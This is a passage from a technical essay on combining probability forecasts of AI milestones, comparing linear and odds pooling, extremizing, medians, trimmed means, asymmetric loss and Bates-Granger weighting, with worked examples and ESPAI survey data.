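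This advantage of averaging odds depends on keeping the weights fixed. The 60% forecaster expected a result like this more than the 1% forecaster did, so seeing it is a reason to trust the 60% forecaster more. If the result had an 80% chance of appearing if AGI comes by 2035, and a 20% chance otherwise, the 60% forecaster's weight should rise from 50% to 73%. With those weights, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 64%, the same as when pooling comes first. Both methods can therefore be consistent, but the linear pool requires new weights after each piece of evidence, while the odds pool requires fixed weights, which is strange if some forecasters keep being surprised.

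Pettigrew and Weisberg test the methods on people who have different evidence about the same thing. Two people start with the same open mind about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in 100 different tosses. Anyone who had seen all 200 tosses would think the coin roughly fair. The linear pool of the two people's views has peaks near 30% and 70%, which is plainly wrong. The geometric pool has a single peak, correctly at 50%, but it reflects only half of the evidence, because it is exactly what a person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses.

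However, they point out that if the two people started with different views, the geometric pool would blend those views as well as the evidence, and someone might want only the evidence. They also show that a formula based on harmonic means recovers combined evidence just as well in some simple cases, so success in those cases isn't a reason to choose the geometric pool over that formula.

The choice also depends on how the forecaster expects to be scored. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Picking one of the two opening forecasters by tossing a coin has an expected log loss of 2.56 if AGI arrives by 2035 and 0.46 if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool's 11% forecast beats the coin toss by 0.35 in both cases. The linear pool's 30.5% forecast beats it by much more than that if AGI arrives, but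 by only 0.10 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden show more generally that, under log loss, logarithmic pooling guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a forecaster at random. Under the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), the linear pool guarantees the largest improvement. In this example it beats the coin toss by 0.087 whether or not AGI arrives by 2035.

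Averaging odds has done slightly better than averaging probabilities in tests on real questions. Across 899 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, the mean of the log odds had an average Brier score of 0.130 and the mean of the probabilities 0.138, where lower is better. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, a larger gain than switching averages. Averaging log odds also tends to produce forecasts closer to 0 or 1, and Metaculus forecasters were underconfident for much of the period. Some of the advantage may therefore come from correcting that underconfidence, and it might disappear with overconfident forecasters.

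### Forecasts that rest on rival assumptions

The linear pool is exactly right in one situation. Suppose the 60% is the chance of AGI by 2035 if today's methods are enough, and the 1% is the chance if AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made yet. These assumptions exclude each other and leave no third case. If each is equally likely to be true, the law of total probability gives

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 1% = 30.5%

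Those three inputs determine which average to use, so 11% is an arithmetic mistake. The weights are the probabilities of the assumptions, and they need not be equal. If someone thinks there is only a 20% chance that today's methods are enough, the answer is 12.8%.

Statisticians do the same thing with competing models and call it *Bayesian model averaging*. Wang and colleagues explain that it is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities of the models given the data so far. Its weakness is that it assumes one of the models is true. If two AI timeline models both leave out a limit on electricity supply, for example, a pool of them will give dates that are too early, whatever the weights.

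When forecasts rest on rival assumptions, averaging odds can also give a very low forecast too much weight. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile if AGI has at least a 2% chance of arriving by 2030. One adviser puts the chance at 10%, and another puts it at one in a billion because of a theory about how intelligence works. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 0.001%, far too low to justify the precaution. But if there is even a one in three chance that the theory is wrong and the first adviser is right, the probability is above 3% and the precaution is worthwhile.

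### Answers of 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which has odds of zero, sets the whole pool to 0% even if a thousand other people said 60%. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and sets the pool to 100%. If a group contains both, the geometric mean of odds is undefined.

ESPAI contains many answers of 0% and 100%. More than a quarter of those who gave a probability for machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 answered 100%. Even where respondents avoided the extremes, their fitted curves run so close to 0% or 100% in most years that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. AI Impacts found that this rounding affects high probabilities more than low ones. Standard computer arithmetic can store a number as small as a billionth of a billionth, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1.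 Very high probabilities therefore become certainties sooner than equally extreme low ones, which biases the pool towards early dates.

*Winsorising* gets round the breakdown by moving extreme answers to a chosen limit. With limits of 1% and 99%, every answer below 1% becomes 1% and every answer above 99% becomes 99%. The trouble is that the limit then helps to decide the result. Take ten forecasters, nine who answer 30% and one who answers 0%:

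| Lower limit | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 16% |
| One in a million | 10% |

No evidence about AI favours any of these rows over the others. Adamczewski concluded the same about the survey data in his analysis for AI Impacts, and declined to use a winsorised pool for a headline result. Powell and colleagues, who work with much better data, also know of no principled way to choose the limit.

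In the table, the linear pool of the ten answers would be 27%, about the same as the odds pool with a 10% limit. Adamczewski found roughly this match for both HLMI and FAOL in the real survey. In other words, using the linear pool on ESPAI is a bit like using odds while refusing to believe any answer below 10% or above 90%. He thinks that is a lot of disbelief, given that the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates. It is, but many respondents gave 0% or 100% for events decades away that others thought a toss-up, and it isn't clear that those answers deserve more belief than the linear pool gives them. (The median avoids the breakdown too, since it doesn't matter how extreme an extreme answer is.)

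### Extremizing, and when it fails

The two forecasters with separate clues both said 80% when the right answer was 94%. No average can get there, because an average never lies outside the range of its members. *Extremizing* deals with this by pushing the pooled forecast further from a starting value. In log odds, with *b* for the starting value, *m* for the pooled forecast and *d* for the strength of the push,

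extremized log odds = *b* + *d*(*m* − *b*)

Setting *d* to 1 leaves the pooled probability unchanged. With a starting probability of 50% and *d* = 2, a pooled 80% becomes 94%, which is the correct result in the example.

The starting value matters as much as the strength of the extremizing. If the two forecasters had started from a shared forecast of 90%, then 80% would mean that each had found evidence against the event. Combining that evidence should lower the forecast to 64%, but extremizing away from 50% would raise it to 94%.

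Extremizing has worked well where there are many past questions to learn from. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, collected forecasts from around 500 people on each of 462 geopolitical events. Powell and colleagues found that extremizing the mean probability lowered its average Brier score from 0.098 to 0.061. Then moving the forecast towards any minority that stood well apart from the rest lowered the score to 0.046. But the more accurate methods also made the most extreme errors. Extremizing improved on the plain mean for about 85% of the events, but did not help, or did harm, on the rest.

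The right strength varies between groups and over time. On the Metaculus questions, a strength of about 1.5 improved the log odds average, while a strength of 2.5 gave a worse log loss than no push. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and about 4% in the period that followed, so a strength fitted to the early years would have been too high later. Unless past forecasts were already perfect, one can always find a strength that would have improved them, but it may not improve the next one.

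Most of the conditions that would justify extremizing are missing for AI milestones. Forecasters share so much information that two forecasts of 80% are far from being two independent pieces of evidence. The ESPAI answers look overconfident in places, and extremizing makes overconfidence worse. A minority of the survey's respondents gives a high probability to FAOL by 2040 and by 2060, while most give it almost none, but no record shows whether such minorities on AI tend to be well informed.

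Extremizing can also sharply lower the near-term probabilities in a timeline forecast. Pushing every point of the 2023 HLMI forecast away from 50% with a strength of 1.55 leaves the midpoint at 2047 but cuts the chance of HLMI by 2027 from 10% to about 3%. This happens because extremizing treats 50% as the natural starting view, even for an event only a few years away. Without past errors to justify extremizing, it is better not to do it.

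### Rival models or different evidence?

The choice of method depends on what the forecasters would believe if they shared everything they know. If they would settle on one of the original forecasts, but nobody can yet tell which, they hold rival models of the world and the linear pool fits. If they would move towards each other, they hold different evidence about the same process, and the geometric mean of odds fits better.

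The forecasters centred on 2035 and 2055 could disagree for either of two reasons. If one thinks that today's methods will lead to AGI and the other thinks that a missing discovery will take decades, the combined forecast should keep both peaks, and 2045 is a poor guess. If they agree on what AGI will take, but one has studied progress in software and the other has studied the supply of chips, 2045 is a sensible guess. In this second case, averaging quantiles gives much the same answer as averaging odds and is easier to explain, provided that the curves have similar shapes and nobody answers "never".

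The choice often makes little difference. For forecasts of 20% and 60%, averaging the probabilities gives 40%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 38%. The choice matters when some probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, which for timelines usually means at the earliest and latest dates.

For a large anonymous survey such as ESPAI, averaging probabilities (the linear pool) is the safer default. Respondents use different models and evidence, nobody can ask them why they answered 0%, and the method's main fault is that the combined forecast is too wide. Averaging odds is better for a few careful forecasters who avoid extreme answers and explain their reasoning.

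A mixed group can use both methods in turn. For example, three forecasters who expect today's methods to be enough might give AGI by 2035 a chance of 50%, 60% and 75%, while two who think a new discovery is needed give it 1% and 4%. People within each camp share a model but differ in evidence, so the group can pool their odds, which gives 62% and 2%. It can then combine the camps with the linear pool, weighting each by how likely its assumption is to be true. Equal weights on the camps give 32%, and a 30% weight on the first camp gives 20%. Weighting all five forecasters equally would have put 60% of the weight on the first camp only because it has three members.

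## Choosing the mean, the median or a trimmed mean when errors are skewed

The five forecasters in the last example gave 50%, 60%, 75%, 1% and 4%. Their mean is 38% and their median is 50%. If two more sceptics join and also answer 1% and 4%, the mean falls to 28%, but the median falls to 4%. The median lies within whichever camp has more members, so a few extreme answers usually have little effect on it, but it can change sharply when a panel is split evenly and a few people join or leave.

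The common rule of thumb to use the median when data are skewed is too vague for timeline forecasts. A forecaster's curve, a panel's answers and a record of errors can each be skewed, and each case requires a different decision.

### What is skewed

A single forecaster's curve is skewed if it stretches further on one side of its midpoint than on the other, as the Astral Codex Ten curve does. This kind of skew matters when someone turns a finished curve into one date.

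A panel is skewed if its members' answers have a longer tail on one side, and this affects how to combine them. When the 2023 ESPAI asked for the number of years until HLMI is 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years, the 15th percentile was 13 years lower and the 85th percentile was 30 years higher. A panel can be skewed like this even if each member's own probability curve is symmetric.

Skew in forecast errors can be measured only once outcomes are known, and one outcome reveals very little about it. If HLMI arrives in 2040, each forecaster's error is 2040 minus their forecast, so the errors have the same distribution as the forecasts but reversed, and a long tail of late dates becomes a long tail of negative errors. It takes outcomes from many milestones to show whether a forecaster tends to miss by a lot in one direction, and theorems about the best weights for skewed errors can't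 be applied without that record.

### What the mean and the median minimise

A *loss function* is a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible error. The penalty for a ten-year miss is 100 times the penalty for a one-year miss under squared error, and ten times under absolute error.

Take the dates 2030, 2036 and 2060, with a mean of 2042 and a median of 2036:

| Single date chosen | Sum of absolute distances | Sum of squared distances |
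|---|---|---|
| 2036 (median) | 30 | 612 |
| 2042 (mean) | 36 | 504 |

The median always gives the smallest sum of absolute distances, shown in the first column. Moving a guess one year later puts it a year further from every date behind it and a year closer to every date ahead of it. This reduces the sum as long as more dates lie ahead than behind, so the sum is smallest at the middle date. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean, where the distances on the two sides cancel out and the slope, −2 times the sum of (*x*ᵢ − *c*) for a guess *c*, is zero.

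These guarantees hold for whatever dates one puts in. If the dates are a panel's answers, the median is the best summary of those answers under absolute error, but it need not be the best forecast. Minimising a forecast's expected error requires the possible arrival dates weighted by their probabilities, and so a pooled curve. ESPAI's published date of 2047 uses both the mean and the median, because it is the median of a mean curve.

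Any probability of "never" makes the pooled curve's mean infinite, which leaves few ways to turn the curve into one date. The choice between mean and median is therefore about how to combine the forecasters.

When forecasters' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median is less precise than the mean. In a large panel, the variance of the median's error is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean's error, so it takes the median of about 157 forecasters to match the mean of 100. Statisticians call this an efficiency of 64% (2/π). The loss is smaller in small panels, where the efficiency is about 70% with five forecasters and 74% with three.

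Fat tails reverse the result. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, the median of a large panel has half the variance of the mean.

The median's lower efficiency matters much less when forecasters share errors. In the earlier example of 25 forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the error is 7.2 years for the mean and would be about 7.3 years for the median. The 64% figure is therefore a weak argument against using the median for AI milestones.

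### A panel with a long late tail

Estimates of waiting times often scatter by ratios rather than by years, with some people answering half the typical figure and others double. A *lognormal* panel is one whose answers form a bell curve after taking logarithms. Let the median answer be 10 years and the standard deviation on the scale of natural logarithms be 1. About two thirds of the answers then lie between 3.7 and 27 years. The mean is

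10 × *e*^(1²/2) = 16.5 years

About 69% of the panel gives an answer below this mean. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't bring the mean and median together, because they estimate different numbers. With 100 independent forecasters, the mean is typically within about 2.2 years of 16.5, and the median within about 1.3 years of 10. With 10,000, those margins shrink to about 0.2 and 0.1 years.

Whether the mean or the median is closer to the truth depends on how the forecasters err. If each forecaster is as likely to double the true wait as to halve it, the true wait is about 10 years and the median is right. If the forecasters are right on average in years, with many answers somewhat too short and a few much too long, the true wait is 16.5 years and the mean is right. Both accounts fit the same set of answers, so only past outcomes could show which one is correct.

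Neither the mean nor the median removes an error that most of the panel shares. If everyone in this panel used a projection that halves all waiting times, the true wait would be 20 years. The median would be ten years too early and the mean 3.5 years too early, but the mean would do better only because the long tail happened to offset some of the shared mistake. If the projection doubled all waiting times instead, the true wait would be five years and the mean would be further off than the median. For this panel, the mean is closer than the median only when the true wait is above 13.2 years. The median is robust to bad answers only when they are a minority.

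The ESPAI answers look a lot like this invented panel, up to a point. AI Impacts lists these figures for the half of the 2023 respondents who gave years until HLMI:

| Probability of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years | 457,000 years |

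In the 50% row, the median is 2.9 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is 2.5 times the median. These percentiles are nearly symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. If the answers followed a lognormal distribution with that spread and a median of 20 years, their mean would be about 31 years. The actual mean is more than forty times as large because a few answers are far larger than that distribution would predict. A single answer of a million years among about 850 answers would add nearly 1,200 years to the mean.

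Ordinary skew explains about 11 years of the gap between the averages, and a few extreme answers explain the rest. The 1,310-year figure is not a usable forecast. Choosing between 20 and 31 years is harder and depends on the two accounts above.

In a lognormal panel, the geometric mean of the years converges on the same 10 years as the median, with less scatter. But a single answer of zero years makes it zero, and a single "never" makes it infinite. AI Impacts found that it has much the same problems as the geometric mean of odds.

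### Why the median of probabilities matches the median of dates

Averaging probabilities and averaging dates can give very different curves, as the example of forecasters centred on 2035 and 2055 showed, but with an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities always gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates. Adamczewski relied on this in his work for AI Impacts. He thought it was probably a theorem but had neither written nor found a proof. Hora and colleagues had already shown the equivalence under certain conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013).

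A short proof uses *F*ᵢ(*t*) and *Q*ᵢ(*p*) as before, where *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the first date at which forecaster *i*'s curve reaches *p*. A forecaster gives at least 50% by 2040 exactly when their 50% date is no later than 2040. In general, *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p* exactly when *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*. Suppose there are 2*k* + 1 forecasters, so the smallest majority is *k* + 1.

1. The median probability for year *t* is at least *p* exactly when at least *k* + 1 forecasters give at least *p*.
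2. Those are the same people whose dates for *p* are no later than *t*.
3. At least *k* + 1 dates are no later than *t* exactly when the median date is no later than *t*.

The curve of median probabilities therefore first reaches *p* on the median date for *p*. This is true for every *p*, so the two methods give the same curve. A forecaster whose curve never reaches *p* counts as having a date later than all others.

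With an even number of forecasters there are two middle answers, which are usually averaged. Averaging the two middle probabilities is a small linear pool, and averaging the two middle dates is a small quantile average. With only two forecasters, the median is the mean, so for the curves centred on 2035 and 2055, averaging probabilities gives 42% by 2040 and averaging dates gives 16%. In a survey of 1,700 people, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference doesn't matter, but in a panel of four or six it can. Always using the higher of the two middle probabilities makes the methods agree again, because it matches the earlier of the two middle dates.

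This property is convenient because nobody has to defend a choice of direction, but it has no bearing on accuracy. Adamczewski chose the median for his headline curve only for this convenience, and rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

### What the median does to ESPAI's curves

AI Impacts compared the mean and the median of the respondents' fitted curves for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations. In all six cases, the median curve starts below the mean curve, so it gives early dates less probability, and later crosses it and stays above.

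The reason is that the panel's skew changes direction for later forecast years. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up. By 2200 the median is above the mean. By 2500 most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened, but a minority still gives it a low probability, which pulls the mean down. HLMI shows the same pattern with less extreme skew.

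A median curve is steeper than a mean curve, so it makes the group look more certain of the date. The mean curve for FAOL takes 792 years to go from 20% (in 2051) to 80% (in 2843). Adamczewski's median curve, which mixes HLMI and FAOL answers, takes 55 years. The two curves also differ in their mix of questions and in how they were fitted, but most of the gap comes from the late tail, which delays the mean curve's rise and barely affects the median.

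*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* offers some support for the steeper curve. If forecasters are independent and well calibrated, the median of their probabilities is better calibrated than the mean. That fits the earlier finding that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. ESPAI respondents probably meet neither condition, because they share information and look overconfident in places.

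What happens at early dates matters more for most decisions. The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their raw answers show the effect without any fitted curves:

| Milestone and period | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | 35% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 55% | 95% |
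| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 2% | 12% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 10% | 25% | 60% |

At least 15% of respondents gave FAOL a chance of 10% or more within ten years. The median for that period is 0%, and it would still be 0% if all of those respondents had answered 99%. Someone considering a precaution that is worthwhile at a 5% risk would therefore take it if they relied on the mean, but not if they relied on the median.

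A few people in the minority may have misread the question, and others may be badly overconfident. But the median ignores the probabilities they give whether or not their reasons are good, and only their number affects the height of the curve. If there is reason to think that one in seven informed people could be right about an early date, a pool for planning should keep some of that probability, as the mean does.

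### What happened when a forecasting hub switched to the median

The U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub made the best-documented switch from mean to median. Each Monday, it combined forecasts from teams in universities, companies and government. It began in April 2020 with weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead for the country, the states, Washington, D.C., and six territories, and added reported cases that July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its official forecasts on the combined ones. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) describe the Hub's methods and how well they performed in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*.

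Each team submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths it thought the true count had a 90% chance of staying at or below. There were 23 such levels for deaths and seven for cases in the United States. The Hub combined the teams' numbers separately at each level, so both its mean and its median were horizontal, like averaging dates. All the teams had equal weight. (The Hub later tried weights based on past accuracy as well.)

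The Hub first used the mean, but switched to the median in July 2020 because teams occasionally submitted wildly inaccurate forecasts. The causes included software errors, wrong assumptions and models that handled unusual data poorly. For example, Ohio's reported deaths spiked in February 2021, and a revision a week later spread those deaths over earlier dates. Some teams' models used the spike without correcting for it, and the forecasts for Ohio differed by orders of magnitude.

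Ray and colleagues scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which adds up a forecast's misses at all its quantile levels. The median had better average and worst-case scores than the mean in most of the comparisons, often by a large margin. This advantage came mostly from a few occasions when the mean failed badly, generally because one team's forecast was extreme. In most weeks the two scored about the same. The median also generally beat the mean in a similar European project.

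Combined forecasts of cases tended to be too low, and the median made this worse. Actual case counts exceeded the quantiles of the median forecast more often than they should have, so the median was less well calibrated than the mean. Forecasts of deaths were better centred but too narrow, and neither method was consistently better calibrated for them. The median probably lowered the case forecasts further because epidemic forecasts have a long tail of high numbers, which a median discounts whether they are mistakes or correct warnings of a new wave.

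The Hub's reason for switching applies directly to averaging dates in AI forecasts, since one careless answer can move the mean by centuries. It applies much less to averaging probabilities, because a probability can't go above 100%. In a panel of *n* people, one absurd answer can move the mean probability by at most 100/*n* percentage points. That is 25 points in a panel of four but less than 0.1 points in a survey of 1,714, so a large linear pool already has most of the protection that the Hub needed a median to get.

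### Trimmed and winsorised means

A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. A *winsorised mean* instead moves those answers in to the nearest remaining value. A mean is the case with no trimming, and a median is what is left after trimming almost half from each side. For the lognormal panel with a median of 10 years, the results are:

| Share dropped or moved at each end | Trimmed mean | Winsorised mean |
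|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 years | 16.5 years |
| 1% | 15.3 years | 16.0 years |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 14.8 years |
| 10% | 12.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 25% | 10.7 years | 11.5 years |

Trimming the same share from both ends of a skewed panel shifts the average. In this panel the latest answers are much further from the centre than the earliest ones, so 10% trimming moves the average more than four years earlier. Trimming is good for removing freak answers, but it doesn't resolve which measure of the centre is right, and the share to trim also has to be justified.

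Studies of forecasts with known outcomes don't settle the choice either. Wang and colleagues report little consensus on whether the mean or the median predicts better. McNees (1992) found no significant difference, Stock and Watson (2004) favoured the mean, and Agnew (1985) favoured the median. Jose and Winkler (2008) found trimmed and winsorised means attractive when the individual forecasts vary a lot. AI timelines vary a lot, but Jose and Winkler's recommendation rests partly on accuracy that they could check against known outcomes.

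Trimming is risky because an extreme forecast may be the only correct one. Ray and colleagues saw this as a serious problem when they considered removing outlying forecasts before combining the rest. Cases sometimes grew exponentially, and occasionally only one or two models predicted that growth, so a filter would have removed the best forecasts when they were most useful. In ESPAI, trimming the highest and lowest 15% of answers about the chance of FAOL within ten years would remove nearly everyone who gave it a substantial chance.

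Light trimming is still worthwhile when averaging dates. Dropping 5% at each end would remove the few answers of "never" that made the mean 90% date of FAOL useless. Analysts should fix the share before seeing the result, so that they can't adjust it until they get a date they favour. They should also trim both ends, because dropping only the implausibly late answers would bias the average towards early dates.

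Trimming helps less when averaging probabilities from a large panel, and it can discard an informative minority. In a small panel, trimming is crude. With four answers, dropping the highest and lowest and averaging the rest gives the median. It is more useful to ask whoever gave an outlying answer for their reasons, and to correct the answer only if it was a mistake.

### When being surprised early costs more

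Squared error and absolute error both penalize a forecast equally whether the milestone comes ten years early or ten years late. Few people who use timelines are harmed equally by both. If a government prepares safety rules for 2047 and HLMI arrives in 2035, the government has no rules for twelve years. If HLMI arrives in 2059 instead, the government has spent some money too soon.

An *asymmetric* loss function assigns different costs to the two directions. In the simplest version, every year of being caught unprepared costs *a*, and every year of being ready too soon costs *b*. Consider postponing the target date by a short time. With probability *F*(*t*) the milestone has already happened by then, and the delay adds to the unprepared period at a rate of *a*. With probability 1 − *F*(*t*) it has not, and the delay saves *b*. The best date is where the two balance:

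*a* × *F*(*t*) = *b* × (1 − *F*(*t*)), which gives *F*(*t*) = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If preparing too late is as bad as preparing too early, the best date is the median of the curve, where the probability that HLMI has arrived reaches 50%. If preparing too late is four times as bad, the best date is where the probability reaches 20%, and if it is nine times as bad, 10%. The 2023 mean curve reaches these levels in 2047, 2031 and 2027. The same pooled forecast can therefore justify preparing for 2047 or for 2027, depending only on how much worse it is to prepare too late.

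Other loss functions give different adjustments. Christoffersen and Diebold (1994), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, worked out the best forecast exactly for two leading cases and developed numerical methods for harder ones. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Optimal forecast combination under asymmetric loss and regime-switching*, uses one in which costs rise with the square of the error *e*:

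loss = (1 − α)*e*² if *e* is positive, and α*e*² if *e* is zero or negative

Setting α = 0.8 gives early surprises four times the weight of late ones of the same size. For a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of ten years, the best date under this loss is about 5.5 years before the midpoint. Under the simpler loss with the same ratio, it is 8.4 years before. Anyone who quotes a deliberately early date should state both the ratio and the loss function.

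The costs should enter only at this last step, after the pooling. Giving extra weight to forecasters with early dates instead produces a curve that no longer represents what the panel believes, and people with other costs can't use it. The rule above needs a curve that represents the panel's beliefs, especially in its early part, where the median can hide minority views that the mean includes. This kind of planning is therefore another reason to pool probabilities with the mean.

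Some published dates may already include a safety margin. A 2008 analysis by Elliott and colleagues, cited by Monostoriné Grolmusz, found that close to 30% of individual forecasts of output growth in surveys of American economists were biased. Forecasters tended to predict too little growth, which suggests that they considered predicting too much a worse error. Academics' forecasts fitted a nearly symmetric loss function, while those of economists in banking and industry fitted a more lopsided one. People who write about AI timelines may have similar incentives, in either direction. A researcher who says "2030" to be on the safe side may privately put the 50% date at 2036, and a planner who then moves the date earlier again adds a second safety margin. Asking forecasters for probabilities at several dates reduces this risk, because it gives them less room to choose a safe-sounding date.

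### Whether skew should change the weights

So far every forecaster has had equal weight. An asymmetric loss can in principle change which forecasters should get more weight, but only if the forecasters' errors are skewed differently.

If every weighted mix of the errors follows a bell curve, the expected loss of each mix depends only on its average error and standard deviation. One can then choose the weights that minimize the standard deviation, which are the same as under squared error, and shift the combined date by a constant to suit the loss function.

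This separation fails when errors are skewed. Suppose forecaster A is usually one year too early (an error of +1) but one time in ten is nine years too late (an error of −9). Forecaster B has errors of −1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise. Both are right on average, both have a mean squared error of 9, and their errors are independent, so minimizing mean squared error gives each of them half the weight. If squared errors count four times as much when the event arrives earlier than forecast, the average loss is 33.3 for A alone and 11.7 for B alone, because A's rare large errors get the heavier penalty. Equal weights give an average loss of 11.3, and the best weights, 26% on A and 74% on B, reduce it to 8.7.

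Elliott and Timmermann (2004) worked out this effect in general in *Optimal forecast combinations under general loss functions and forecast error distributions*. They show that asymmetric loss and skewed errors together can reverse the forecast combination puzzle, so that estimated weights beat equal ones, and that the best weights can change a great deal with the amount of asymmetry and skew. Van Eijk, in *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, also argues that the usual case for equal weights doesn't hold under asymmetric loss.

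In *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, Chan and Pauwels (2023) find that squared and absolute error lead to the same optimal weights even when the errors are skewed, provided that the weights add up to one and the sample is large. This is compatible with Elliott and Timmermann's result, which concerns how the loss depends on the direction of an error. Squared and absolute error are both symmetric and differ only in how fast the loss grows with the size of the error.

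If the combined error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, its average absolute size is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The weights that minimise the expected squared error, σ², therefore also minimise the expected absolute error. Requiring the weights to add up to one matters because it keeps a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. In one example with two forecasters, Chan and Pauwels get a weight of 0.23 for the first forecaster under both losses. When they make the weights add up to one half instead, they get 0.11 under one loss and 0.16 under the other.

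They also claim that the result needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, which seems too strong. If two forecasters have independent errors of equal variance, one normal and the other Laplace, minimizing expected squared error gives each a weight of 50%. Minimizing expected absolute error gives about 44% to the first and 56% to the second, because Laplace errors are more sharply peaked and so smaller on average for the same variance. The two losses are sure to give the same weights when all weighted averages of the errors differ only in scale, as with normal errors.

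The paper's simulations don't really test the harder cases. The fat-tailed errors come from a joint distribution in which every mix has the same shape, so agreement is guaranteed. The two skewed distributions in the opening example are so close to a bell curve that the skew would hardly show on a chart. A related working paper, *Equivalence of optimal forecast combinations under affine constraints* (2019), also finds in numerical tests that the equivalence holds when errors are skewed. That may well be true as an approximation, since in the counterexample, using 50:50 instead of the best weights raises the average absolute error by only 0.6%.

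Small samples cause more trouble than the theory, because a few extreme quarters can decide which method looks better, as they did when Chan and Pauwels estimated weights for four forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. The survey gave them fewer than 70 quarterly forecasts for each economic indicator between 1999 and 2018. Weights based on absolute error did better for growth, where the 2008 financial crisis produced some huge errors, with a mean squared error of 1.02 against 1.40. They did worse for unemployment (0.68 against 0.53) and about the same for inflation (0.71 against 0.69).

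Applying Elliott and Timmermann's result to AI milestones requires knowing whether a particular forecaster's rare large misses fall on the early or the late side. Learning this takes even more past errors than estimating a variance does, because large misses are rare. Without such a record, a planner who fears an early surprise has much better grounds for keeping the weights equal and choosing an earlier date from the pooled curve than for changing the weights.

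## Setting weights from past errors

Equal weights give a forecaster who usually misses by ten years as much influence as one who usually misses by two. The Bates-Granger method instead computes weights from each forecaster's past errors. It combines single numbers, so for timelines it would weight each forecaster's predicted date rather than their whole probability curve.

### The best weight for two forecasters

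Suppose two forecasters are both right on average. Their errors, *e*₁ and *e*₂, have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight *w* and the second gets 1 − *w*, the error of the combined forecast is

*we*₁ + (1 − *w*)*e*₂

This is also zero on average, so the weight only affects how widely the combined error scatters. Its variance is

*V* = *w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ₁σ₂

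The quantity ρσ₁σ₂ is the *covariance* of the two errors. On a chart against *w*, the variance is a U-shaped curve, which is lowest where its slope is zero:

2*w*σ₁² − 2(1 − *w*)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the Bates-Granger weight on the first forecaster:

*w*\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of *e*₁ − *e*₂. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* show that this variance is positive unless the two forecasters always make the same error, so *w*\* gives a minimum. If the forecasters are equally accurate, each gets a weight of one half, however correlated their errors are.

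Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives the variance that remains at the best weight:

*V*\* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

It is never larger than the variance of the better forecaster alone. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 years, the results are:

| Correlation | Weight on the better forecaster | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
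|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.914 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.077 | 0.985 | 1.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.571 | 0.543 | 2.15 |

The better forecaster alone has a variance of 1, so equal weights do worse than that forecaster in every row.

At a correlation of 0.6, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.077 and the other gets −0.077. The second weight is negative because when the better forecaster misses by one year, the other misses by an average of 1.2 years in the same direction (0.6 × 2/1). If the better forecaster says 2040 and the other says 2050, both are probably too late, and the combined date is about 2039, earlier than either. The weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

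Negative weights are dangerous when the correlation is only a guess. Someone who believed the correlation was 0.9 when it was really 0.2 would give the better forecaster a weight of 1.571 and the other a weight of -0.571. The combined forecast would have a variance of 3.06, about three times that of the better forecaster alone.

### More forecasters, and how many they count for

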